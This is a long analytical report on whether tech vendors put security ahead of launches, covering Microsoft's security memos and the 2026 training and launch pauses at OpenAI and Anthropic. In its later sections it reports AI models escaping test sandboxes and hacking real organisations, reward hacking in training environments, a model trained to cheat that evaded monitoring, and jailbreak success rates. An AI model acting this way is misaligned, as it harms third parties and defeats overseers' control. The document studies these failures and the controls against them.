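The company made clear in an April 2026 revision that it remains free to pause whenever it likes. In November, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quoted Amodei as saying that the delay was meant to meet "a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted it. So a company can slow down without a pledge, but outsiders can't count on it to do so. Amodei has also called for a law that would block the training or launch of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had kept pace. That is consistent with his company's reason for dropping the pledge, since a law would bind its rivals too.

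### Counting the launches that security stopped

A count shows whether a vendor has followed its own rule. For example, a hypothetical vendor tries to launch ten products in a year. Six pass the gate and four fail. The vendor grants exceptions to three of those four and holds one back.

| Product that missed the gate | What was unfinished | Decision | Result by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
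| Support chatbot | Staff could read customers' chats without leaving a record | 30-day exception | Fixed on day 21 |
| Calendar assistant | Tokens never expired | 30-day exception | Fixed on day 29 |
| Invoice agent | The agent could email files out without a person's approval | 30-day exception | Renewed three times, still unfixed |
| Coding agent for the vendor's own staff | The agent could reach stored passwords | Held for five weeks | Fixed before launch |

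Security conflicted with the launch date for four of the vendor's ten products. Security took priority in one of those four cases, whatever the vendor's written policy. The vendor could still truthfully tell customers that all ten products went through a security gate.

If that policy gave security strict priority, the vendor broke it three times. Equal standing is harder to judge from so few cases. An executive equally likely to decide either way would have about a 31% chance of siding with security at most once in four conflicts. If the pattern continued for three years, with security winning 3 of 12 conflicts, the chance of so few wins would fall to about 7%. Equal standing doesn't require an even split, though, because minor flaws may deserve exceptions.

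The count should therefore include what was at stake each time, because a vendor that stops launches only when doing so costs little has not put security first. In this example, the vendor held back the product that no customer was waiting for, but released the invoice agent, probably the most dangerous of the four, and kept it available.

The total can also understate or overstate how often security wins. A team that expects to miss the gate may postpone its own launch before anyone records a conflict, so the vendor should also count dates that teams moved for security reasons. Other teams may pass by underrating their flaws. To catch this, someone outside the product teams could pick two of the six products that passed and rate their flaws again without seeing the original ratings. If either product fails on the new ratings, there were more than four conflicts, and security lost more of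 them than the vendor thought.

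## How Microsoft's security-first rule has worked since 2002

Among large vendors, Microsoft has the longest public record with a rule of this kind. In memos in 2002 and 2024, it told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflict. Between the memos, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, and a government review concluded that Microsoft had drifted from the first memo.

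### The 2002 memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, emailed every employee a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Viruses had embarrassed the company during the previous year, and Gates wrote that the software's features wouldn't matter unless customers trusted it. He told staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they would "need to choose security".

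Gates's reasons were commercial. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a platform for programs that work together over the internet, and he feared that people would not use it if they thought it was unsafe. The timing fits Anderson's account of platform companies, since Windows had won its market years earlier. Michael Cherry, an analyst who followed Microsoft, noted in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002) that this was the company's third security initiative in a year. He thought it was more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

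Microsoft then stopped work on Windows. It planned for 7,000 programmers to spend February on security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, but the halt seems to have lasted longer. InformIT's *Understanding Microsoft's Security Philosophy in Windows Server 2003* puts it at two months, and Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, at 10 to 12 weeks. Developers used the time to search the source code for flaws. The halt delayed the next server version of Windows and updates to Windows XP and Windows 2000, all of which customers were waiting for.

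### The review before release

During the halt, Microsoft crammed security work that should have run through the whole project into a few weeks. It therefore turned that work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard were helping to run the process when they described it in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005).

While designing a product, the team does threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want from each part and how the attacker could get it. While writing the code, the team scans it with automated tools and feeds the program malformed input to see what breaks. Once the product works, the team reviews the code again, including code from earlier versions. Two to six months before completion, a central security team that doesn't answer to the product team does a Final Security Review.

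The reviewers interview the product team and try to break into major products. They also re-examine bugs that the team first marked as security problems and later decided were harmless, which guards against teams downgrading flaws to protect a launch date. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the team is supposed to fix the flaws and address their cause, for example by improving its training.

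By 2005 Microsoft was making the process compulsory for software that handled personal information, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Simple games for young children were exempt. Michael Howard told eWeek that the process was "absolutely mandatory" and that the order came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer (*Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*).

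The review was compulsory, but failing it did not automatically stop a launch. Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that it gave top management an overall picture of how well the product would withstand attack. So Microsoft's rule worked more like giving security equal standing than strict priority, with executives deciding the hard cases. Lipner and Howard also wrote that the 2002 reviews would have been much more difficult without top management's active support.

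### Forty bulletins against nine

Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), published the week after the memo, explained how to judge Microsoft by its results. Microsoft's preferred result was a comparison of Windows 2000, a server product released before the new process, with Windows Server 2003, which had been through most of it. Microsoft counted the "critical" or "important" security bulletins (notices announcing a fix) during each product's first 320 days on sale. The count fell from 40 to 9, or 78%.

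Other versions of the comparison show a smaller drop. Howard said in an interview that Microsoft had found 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year. eWeek reported 62 bulletins for the older product and 24 for the newer one, a drop of 61%. eWeek's count and the 320-day count probably cover different periods or use different rules. If they used the same rules and eWeek's covered the first year, 15 of the newer product's 24 bulletins would have come in the last 45 days.

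Even a consistent count of bulletins would be incomplete evidence of a product's security. Bulletins record only the flaws that somebody found and Microsoft fixed, so a product that researchers ignore looks safer than one they study closely. Microsoft also assigned the severity ratings. It added the "important" level after Windows 2000 came out, and Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explained that staff had re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. That was the right approach, but the ratings still depended on Microsoft's judgment of its own products.

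The comparison also doesn't show which change helped. Microsoft had switched off less commonly used services in Windows Server 2003 because a flaw in a service that isn't running is much harder to exploit (Howard, 2003, *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*). Its web server had only one security bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. A vendor that copied Microsoft's reviews but left every feature switched on might see much less benefit.

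Lipner and Howard said it was too early to make conclusive claims, but the drop is large on every count, and they reported improvements in Microsoft's database and email servers after similar work. Ten years after the memo, experts inside and outside the company thought it had made Windows much harder to break into, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*. The rule probably improved the software Microsoft shipped in those years.

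### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, the Chinese group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

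The group had obtained a signing key, the secret that Microsoft uses to mark tokens as genuine. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for any account it covers, while a stolen token gives access to only one. This key was supposed to cover only consumer email, but a second flaw let its tokens work for Microsoft's business email too.

The key dated from 2016. Cloud providers replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage. It hadn't finished building an automatic system, and nothing warned staff that a key was getting old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

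The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had bought a more expensive licence that included a log of who opened which mail, and had written its own alarm using that log. Customers on ordinary licences didn't have the log, and the board told cloud providers to stop charging extra for such records. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had got the key. It had also left a mistaken explanation on its website for six months.

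The board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It described a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", quoted Gates's memo at length and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. It advised the company's leaders to consider giving feature work lower priority until they had made substantial security improvements. It also said Microsoft should always deal with security risks before deploying new features.

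The board's advice about features didn't cover Microsoft's decision to stop replacing the key, which protected customers from another outage but exposed them to theft. Gates had ranked security above features, but he had also listed availability beside security as an aim of the same programme, so his memo did not settle a conflict between the two. The Final Security Review didn't help either, because it examines software before release, and this key belonged to a service that had been running for years. AI vendors that host their own products face the same kind of choice whenever a security change might interrupt the service.

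### The warnings about single sign-on

In another case, security did conflict with a feature. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, said that in 2016 he found a weakness in a Microsoft login product. Customers could protect themselves in the meantime only by turning off a popular feature that let users reach nearly every work program with a single login, according to an article by the American investigative news organisation ProPublica, reprinted in Asia Times.

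Harris said that Microsoft rebuffed him for years. According to CPO Magazine's summary of his account, a product leader told him that admitting the problem would shake customers' confidence, and Microsoft was then preparing a major bid for government cloud business. Harris left in August 2020. Within months, ProPublica reported, it emerged that Russian state hackers had used the weakness in the SolarWinds attack to take data from several federal agencies.

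Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. This defense has some merit, because the hackers had to be inside a customer's network before they could use the weakness. But the weakness then let them move from that network into the customer's cloud accounts, and most customers never got to choose between the convenience and the risk. The claim about Microsoft's motive rests largely on Harris's word.

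In 2021 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that the SolarWinds hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service, according to ProPublica's newsletter (2024). When ProPublica published Harris's story on 13 June 2024, Smith was due before Congress again. In his prepared testimony he accepted responsibility for every issue in the review board's report, according to NHPR (2024). That report was about the stolen key, not Harris's warnings.

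### The 2024 memo

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the board finished its work. On 3 May 2024, about a month after the board's report came out, chief executive Satya Nadella told all staff in a memo that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security". The memo, quoted in CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft*, gave new features and support for old systems as examples of what might have to wait.

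This rule is better than the one from 2002. "Another priority" includes keeping a service running, so the rule would have applied to the decision about the key. It also covers old products, which often need security work that nobody sees at a launch.

To back up the rule, Microsoft made security part of every employee's evaluation, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. From the 2025 financial year, security also counted towards senior executives' pay.

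Little of Nadella's pay depended directly on security. Fintool's *Satya Nadella* lists a target bonus of $7.5 million for that year. Financial results determined 70% of it, and the other 30% depended on three areas, including security. If the three counted equally, security was worth about $750,000 at target. His total pay for the year was more than $96 million, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025), so the security portion would be less than 1% of it. The cut to his previous year's bonus, which Nadella himself had requested, probably sent a clearer signal.

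### The Secure Future Initiative

By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months into the initiative, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 person-years, compared with about 1,600 for the 2002 halt even if all 7,000 programmers had stopped for a full twelve weeks.

But in 2002 Microsoft also delayed its main products. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Thurrott rejected the company's claim to the largest security engineering effort in history because, unlike in 2002, it had not halted development of its core software. Microsoft was also rushing to add AI to everything. A rich company can improve security by hiring more people, without delaying a launch. That is good for customers, but it is little evidence of whether the company would choose security over a launch if it couldn't have both.

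Microsoft's fourth and latest report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If it still has 28, ten are in none of these groups more than two and a half years after it began.

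Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives more specific figures:

- Sign-in protection that resists phishing (tricking people into giving up their login) covers 99.97% of pairs of users and devices at Microsoft.
- Staff have removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources.
- Default settings stop 83% of the systems that build Microsoft's software from fetching outside code from unapproved sources.

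These are mostly measures of coverage, and Microsoft reported them itself. High coverage is useful, but attackers look for the gaps, so the 17% of build systems without the new default deserve more attention than the 99.97% figure. The break-in by Russian state hackers that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, for example, centred on a test account without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), as TechTarget noted.

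### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, 17 days after Nadella's memo. Recall is an AI feature that saves an image of a PC's screen every few seconds so the user can later search for anything that appeared there. Microsoft planned to launch it on 18 June as a main selling point of a new line of PCs.

Security researchers, including former Microsoft employee Kevin Beaumont, soon showed that malware on a user's PC could copy Recall's whole record of what the user had seen. Microsoft promised changes on 7 June and withdrew Recall from the launch on 13 June, the day of Smith's testimony. Volunteer testers got a redesigned version in November, and general release followed in April 2025, ten months late.

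| | Plan in May 2024 | Version released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On, unless the user switched it off | Off, unless the user switches it on; the user can also remove it |
| Opening the record | Being logged in to the PC was enough | The user must prove who they are again with Windows Hello, which normally checks a face or fingerprint |
| Stored images and text | Readable by other software once the user had logged in | Encrypted, with keys tied to a security chip and to Windows Hello |
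| Processing | In the ordinary part of Windows | In an isolated area of memory that other programs cannot read |
| Passwords and card numbers | Saved if they appeared on screen | A filter, on by default, tries to leave them out |

Microsoft spent the delay redesigning Recall. Hunting for individual bugs would have helped little, because any malicious program on the PC could have read the original record without exploiting a bug.

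The rule did not stop Microsoft from announcing a product that kept an easily copied record of everything its users looked at, just after its chief executive had told staff to put security first. After outsiders objected publicly, though, the company delayed the product, which it badly wanted to sell, and customers got a much safer one.

### Failures since the second memo

In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of servers on which organisations ran their own copies of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had released fixes earlier that month, but the attackers found ways around them, and Microsoft had to issue emergency updates.

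The same month, a Dutch researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, told Microsoft about a flaw in Entra ID, the service that manages logins for its business customers. An old interface failed to check which customer one kind of internal token came from. Mollema could have used the flaw to act as an administrator at almost any of those customers. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had abused it. As in the 2023 flaw, Microsoft's systems had accepted tokens they should have refused.

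Both failures involved older technology, so they are weak evidence about how Microsoft now treats launches. They are better evidence that an order from senior management takes years to reach all the systems a company already runs.

The number of fixes is an even less useful measure of security now than it was in 2003. Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in October 2026, nearly eight times the 180 it fixed in the same month a year earlier, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). Krebs's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits AI tools for finding so many, and only one of the flaws was already under attack. On 5 November, Microsoft said Windows had not become less secure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软回应称 Win11 安全未恶化，只是 AI 找出了更多漏洞* (2026).

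That is plausible, since other companies are finding more flaws as well. Microsoft said at its November conference that publicly recorded vulnerabilities across all vendors had risen from roughly 40,000 in 2024 to over 96,000 in 2026 (Business Standard, *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, 2026). But the October flaws were in products that Microsoft had already released, two decades after it made security reviews compulsory. The reviews evidently missed many flaws that better tools could find. Customers also have to install the fixes, and fewer than half of the business devices in a sample Microsoft examined had them after two weeks.

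### What outlasts a memo

Gates began his 2002 memo by saying that he wrote about the company's highest priority every few years. Earlier memos had covered .NET and the internet. A priority announced this way tends to last until the next one is announced. In 2014 Microsoft broke up the separate group that had led the security programme and moved its staff to other divisions.

Both security memos also followed public embarrassment. Nadella has kept repeating his message, and Microsoft's *2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) again promised "security above all else". But staff will learn how much he means it when Microsoft has gone several years without a scandal and a rival is about to launch first.

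Only Microsoft's leaders could have stopped work on Windows for two months. But the parts of the 2002 effort that lasted best were those that no longer needed their attention, such as compulsory reviews and services that stay off until someone needs them. Replacing signing keys remained an awkward manual job, and people stopped doing it after a bad outage. The board's remedies were a system that replaces keys automatically and an alarm for old ones, both of which would keep working even if the chief executive didn't know about either memo.

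Microsoft could also make its security-first rule easier to check by publishing how many launches it has delayed for security and how many went ahead with exceptions. The headline figures in its July 2026 report include neither number. Outsiders know about Recall's delay mainly because Microsoft had already announced a launch date.

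## AI launches and training runs held back for security in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back launches and training runs in 2026 and published dates and reasons. The disclosures let outsiders examine what each company held back, for how long, what triggered the decision, what had to be true before work resumed, and who outside the company could check. The companies explained the triggers fairly well but gave poor information about outside checks.

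### The test incidents

When developers test how well a model can hack, they often switch off the filters that stop customers from getting help with hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The only protection left may be the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the test runs.

OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox before the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. After checking 141,000 runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A mistake in an outside testing company's environment had left the internet connection open, although Claude had been told there was none. Meta reported a similar mistake in August. In September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked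 about it, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May.

Representative Greg Casar criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to notice the earliest of its incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, partly explains the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company checks a random 5% of its runs and six of them contain a break-in, it has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

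### Twelve decisions compared

Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns patterns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. An environment is a task together with its setting and scoring. A misuse classifier recognises and blocks dangerous requests. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

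| What the company held back | For how long | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its most advanced models, including Astra | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: internal Astra work that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August; no end date given | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | The work meets the controls | Government agencies and safety groups to test the model, but not the pause |
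| OpenAI: larger reinforcement learning runs for later versions of Astra | One large run until 28 August; some small runs still waiting on 1 September | Hugging Face break-in | New requirements for the training environment | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: launch of Astra | Until 3 September; advanced security work limited to testers after that | Critical hacking ability | OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient | Outside testers attacked the safeguards |
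| OpenAI: launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; no end date given | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Not stated | Nobody named |
| Anthropic: most new product features | April to early summer for most teams | Exposure growing faster than defences | Each team meets its exit criteria | Nobody named |
| Anthropic: changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month from April | Cheating by models and faulty tasks | Rebuilt system; repaired environments pass a new review | Nobody named |
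| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | July incidents | Stronger sandboxes, live monitoring, new rules for partners | METR review of the incidents planned |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | July incidents | Live monitoring; manual review for some | METR review of the incidents planned |
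| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | No incident; a higher standard | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Evaluators working inside the company, in principle |
| Anthropic: general release of some new models | No end date given | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | Better classifiers | As above |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Not stated | Testing and controls unfinished | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | As above |

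### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI published its first notice about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. The company said it had decided only the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model weights. Monitors also began reading the notes the model writes to itself while it works, so that security staff could interrupt risky activity. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet these controls and continued the rest.

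By 1 September, OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The rollout began two days after the announcement.

By the time OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical, it considered its safeguards good enough, so the framework's rule about stopping development never forced a full halt. OpenAI deserves some credit for restricting the work 25 days before it was certain, since a company looking for a loophole could have kept testing and said nothing. But OpenAI alone decided when the rule applied and when it had met it.

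The rollout came 27 days after the first notice, but OpenAI gave no original launch date, so the delay itself could have been a few days or several weeks.

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI warned that its filters would sometimes block legitimate work. Limiting one capability in this way is a useful alternative to holding back a whole product. The vendor in Opet's example could launch its calendar assistant on time and leave out the email connection until the token storage was ready. OpenAI's approach has a security drawback, though, because its filters turn away some defenders looking for flaws in their own systems.

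The reinforcement learning pause is harder to assess. A large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework. The company listed the kinds of improvement it had made, such as network controls and expanded monitoring, but did not say what standard any of them had to meet. Ten days may have been plenty of time if most of the work was already under way.

On 28 September OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, KTVU reported. The company said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier, it had called the previous Astra model its most aligned to date. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, that model never went after forbidden targets, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs. The problems with GPT-6.1 suggest that good results for one model are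 a weak guide to the next, even when the two have nearly the same name, so vendors have to repeat the tests for each version.

### Anthropic's spring security drive

In its 31 August announcement, Anthropic also said that its security team had begun a company-wide effort in early April to harden its defences. The effort took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

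Of the decisions in the table, this decision comes closest to what Opet asked for. Anthropic stopped building features, partly to protect its customers' data. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding that data or model weights, and it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Changes like these make whole kinds of theft harder. The feature freeze also resembles Microsoft's 2002 halt.

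The drive had a large gap because it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", as Anthropic acknowledged. If the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months before the July announcement, it happened around the time the drive was starting. Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security, but also said that its internal security had not contributed to them. Both statements can be true because the open connection was at an outside company, one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic, as a customer, therefore had the same problem that Opet complained about.

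Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced filters to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, state clearly what is off limits, and run a live monitor that stops the test if the model goes beyond its task. It also asked them to check that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

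### The two November delays

Amodei announced further delays on 30 November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Some press reports treated two of these steps as one. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a single six-week pause in a model's release, although the passage it quoted from the essay separated the two decisions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also separated them.

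Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new model by six weeks, from November to January. It is also holding back models it has already built from general release until its misuse classifiers improve. Anthropic gave no end date for that hold and did not publish the standard the classifiers must meet.

The release hold reduces risk immediately by keeping capable models away from people who might misuse them. The pre-training delay does not by itself make any existing model safer, so its value depends on how Anthropic uses the time. Mathur reported that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Finishing such protections before training starts makes sense, because a new model's weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist.

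Anthropic is also replacing outside software components with its own, written with Claude's help. This removes some suppliers an attacker could go through. The replacements will have their own flaws, and far fewer outsiders will look for them than for flaws in a widely used component.

Anthropic adopted two smaller measures. It delayed the full internal launch of one model, limiting employees' use while it strengthened monitoring and controls. It will also wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The waiting period is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build their own successors, so it has little to do with security.

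### Security delays and behaviour delays

Companies tend to attribute all these delays to "safety and security". Anthropic's spring drive, OpenAI's stricter controls on internal Astra work, and part of Anthropic's pre-training delay protect systems, data or weights from intruders. Anthropic's holds on general release, and much of the work before Astra's launch, were meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. These measures help protect a bank from hackers who might use the models, but they don't protect the files it has given the vendor.

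GPT-6.1 Astra was held back because of how it behaved, and Anthropic froze its reinforcement learning environments in April for a similar reason. Anthropic's models had been finding ways to earn rewards without doing the tasks. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing this. By spring, its engineers were producing environments faster than its systems could check them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and reinstated them only after repairing them.

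The pauses after the July incidents belong to both groups. The sandbox was not properly sealed, so Claude could reach the internet, and Claude was not careful enough to stop when it saw signs that its targets were real.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how a training fault can turn into a security problem. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so it could cheat. Neither the model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. Another AI model simulated the systems under attack, so the result shows that heavy exposure to such environments can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen on real computers. Anthropic did not blame cheating alone for the July incidents.

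A vendor that delays a launch or training run to restrict access to its model weights can count the accounts with access before and after. It is harder to show that a delay has made a model behave well, because the model can pass every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test.

### What a delay proves

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. The article still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company also mentioned a delay when registering its shares for sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

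Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), dated 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month to pre-training, meant to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and intellectual property, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay Amodei announced five weeks later. It probably is, since the timing fits, but Amodei's reasons in November also included alignment. The filing told investors about a business risk that could reduce revenue, while the later public announcement described a higher standard of safety.

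Outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could in principle check the dates. In early December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators at the leading companies were not getting the full employee-like access they had been promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Companies also choose what to publish and when. Anthropic did not describe its spring drive in detail until 31 August, when it needed to show that it took security seriously. Other delays may never have been announced, and other launches may have gone ahead despite a security team's objections.

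The motives are mixed as well. WPXI reported Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay does put Anthropic at a disadvantage. But Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Amodei has also written that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. A delay that attracts staff and good publicity hurts the company less than it seems to.

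A developer has a strong selfish reason to protect its model weights, which are its most valuable asset. A delay to protect them is therefore weaker evidence that the developer puts its customers' security first than an equally long delay to protect customer data.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an announcement should change a buyer's mind. Suppose the buyer thinks a vendor is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful vendor would announce a security delay in 80% of years, and a careless one with a good press office would do so in 40%. An announcement then raises the chance that the vendor is careful from 50% to 67%. Now suppose an outsider confirms the dates and the reason for the delay. If all the careful vendors that announced a delay could pass this check, but only 10% of all careless vendors could in a given year, the chance rises to 89%. Most of what a buyer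 can learn from a delay depends on the outside check, which is missing or incomplete for most of the decisions in the table.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The pre-training delay is some evidence against that reading, since Anthropic acted alone, but the delay lasted only six weeks.

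Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for caution. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei called for much broader powers to block models. He may have changed his mind, but the draft would not have addressed a theft like the one from Drift's customers.

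### Launches with known weaknesses

Both companies also launched models that they knew had weaknesses. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with something it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can keep trying. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI also has filters behind the model's refusals, so the chance of getting past every safeguard should be much lower. The company accepted the remaining risk, announced it, and limited who could use the most dangerous abilities.

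Anthropic partly blamed the July incidents on its models' tendency to explain away evidence that their targets were real and their willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It had already launched models with both problems and disclosed them in the reports it publishes alongside new models, which is more than many vendors do. But unlike with an exception, nothing happens if a published weakness is still there a year later.

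Other products still launched during the months of delays. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should improve more slowly. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and on 9 November it updated its top models, Fable and Mythos. A buyer who counts only the delays would miss these launches, which may have met every standard the company set, since Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models.

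Holding a model back doesn't always prevent unauthorised access either. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead over competitors as a result. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to the model in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

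## What secure by design means, and why the term is disputed

Many vendors, governments and standards bodies call the goal of security work "secure by design", but they use the term in at least four senses. A product can be secure by design in one sense and not in another.

### Four meanings

The oldest meaning is a set of design principles. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight of them in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The best known is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the access needed for the job. Opet's calendar assistant would break this rule if it could read every email when it needed only the meeting invitations. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, means that a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Security architects still often use "secure by design" in this sense.

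CISA and its partners use the term more broadly, because their 2023 guidance holds makers responsible for customers' security even after the sale. CISA's *Secure by Design* page describes products that meet the standard as those whose makers treat customers' security as "a core business requirement", not just a technical feature. If many customers leave a dangerous setting on, CISA wants the maker to change the default instead of strengthening the advice in its "hardening guide", the manual for locking a product down.

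Auditors and standards bodies often use "secure by design" to mean a documented process. In July, CIS and SAFECode (2026), a security nonprofit and a software industry association, published the latest version of their guide to assessing software makers. The guide is based on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a list of recommended practices, and covers design, coding, default settings, suppliers, code integrity and the repair of flaws. A maker demonstrates its security with records of this work. SAFECode's executive director, Steve Lipner, co-wrote the account of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the best-known process of this kind.

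In its strictest sense, secure by design means removing a whole class of flaw, so that programmers can no longer make the error. SQL injection is a common example. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a database command. An attacker can type a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name. If a company's tools allow only parameterised queries, a careless programmer can't reintroduce the flaw.

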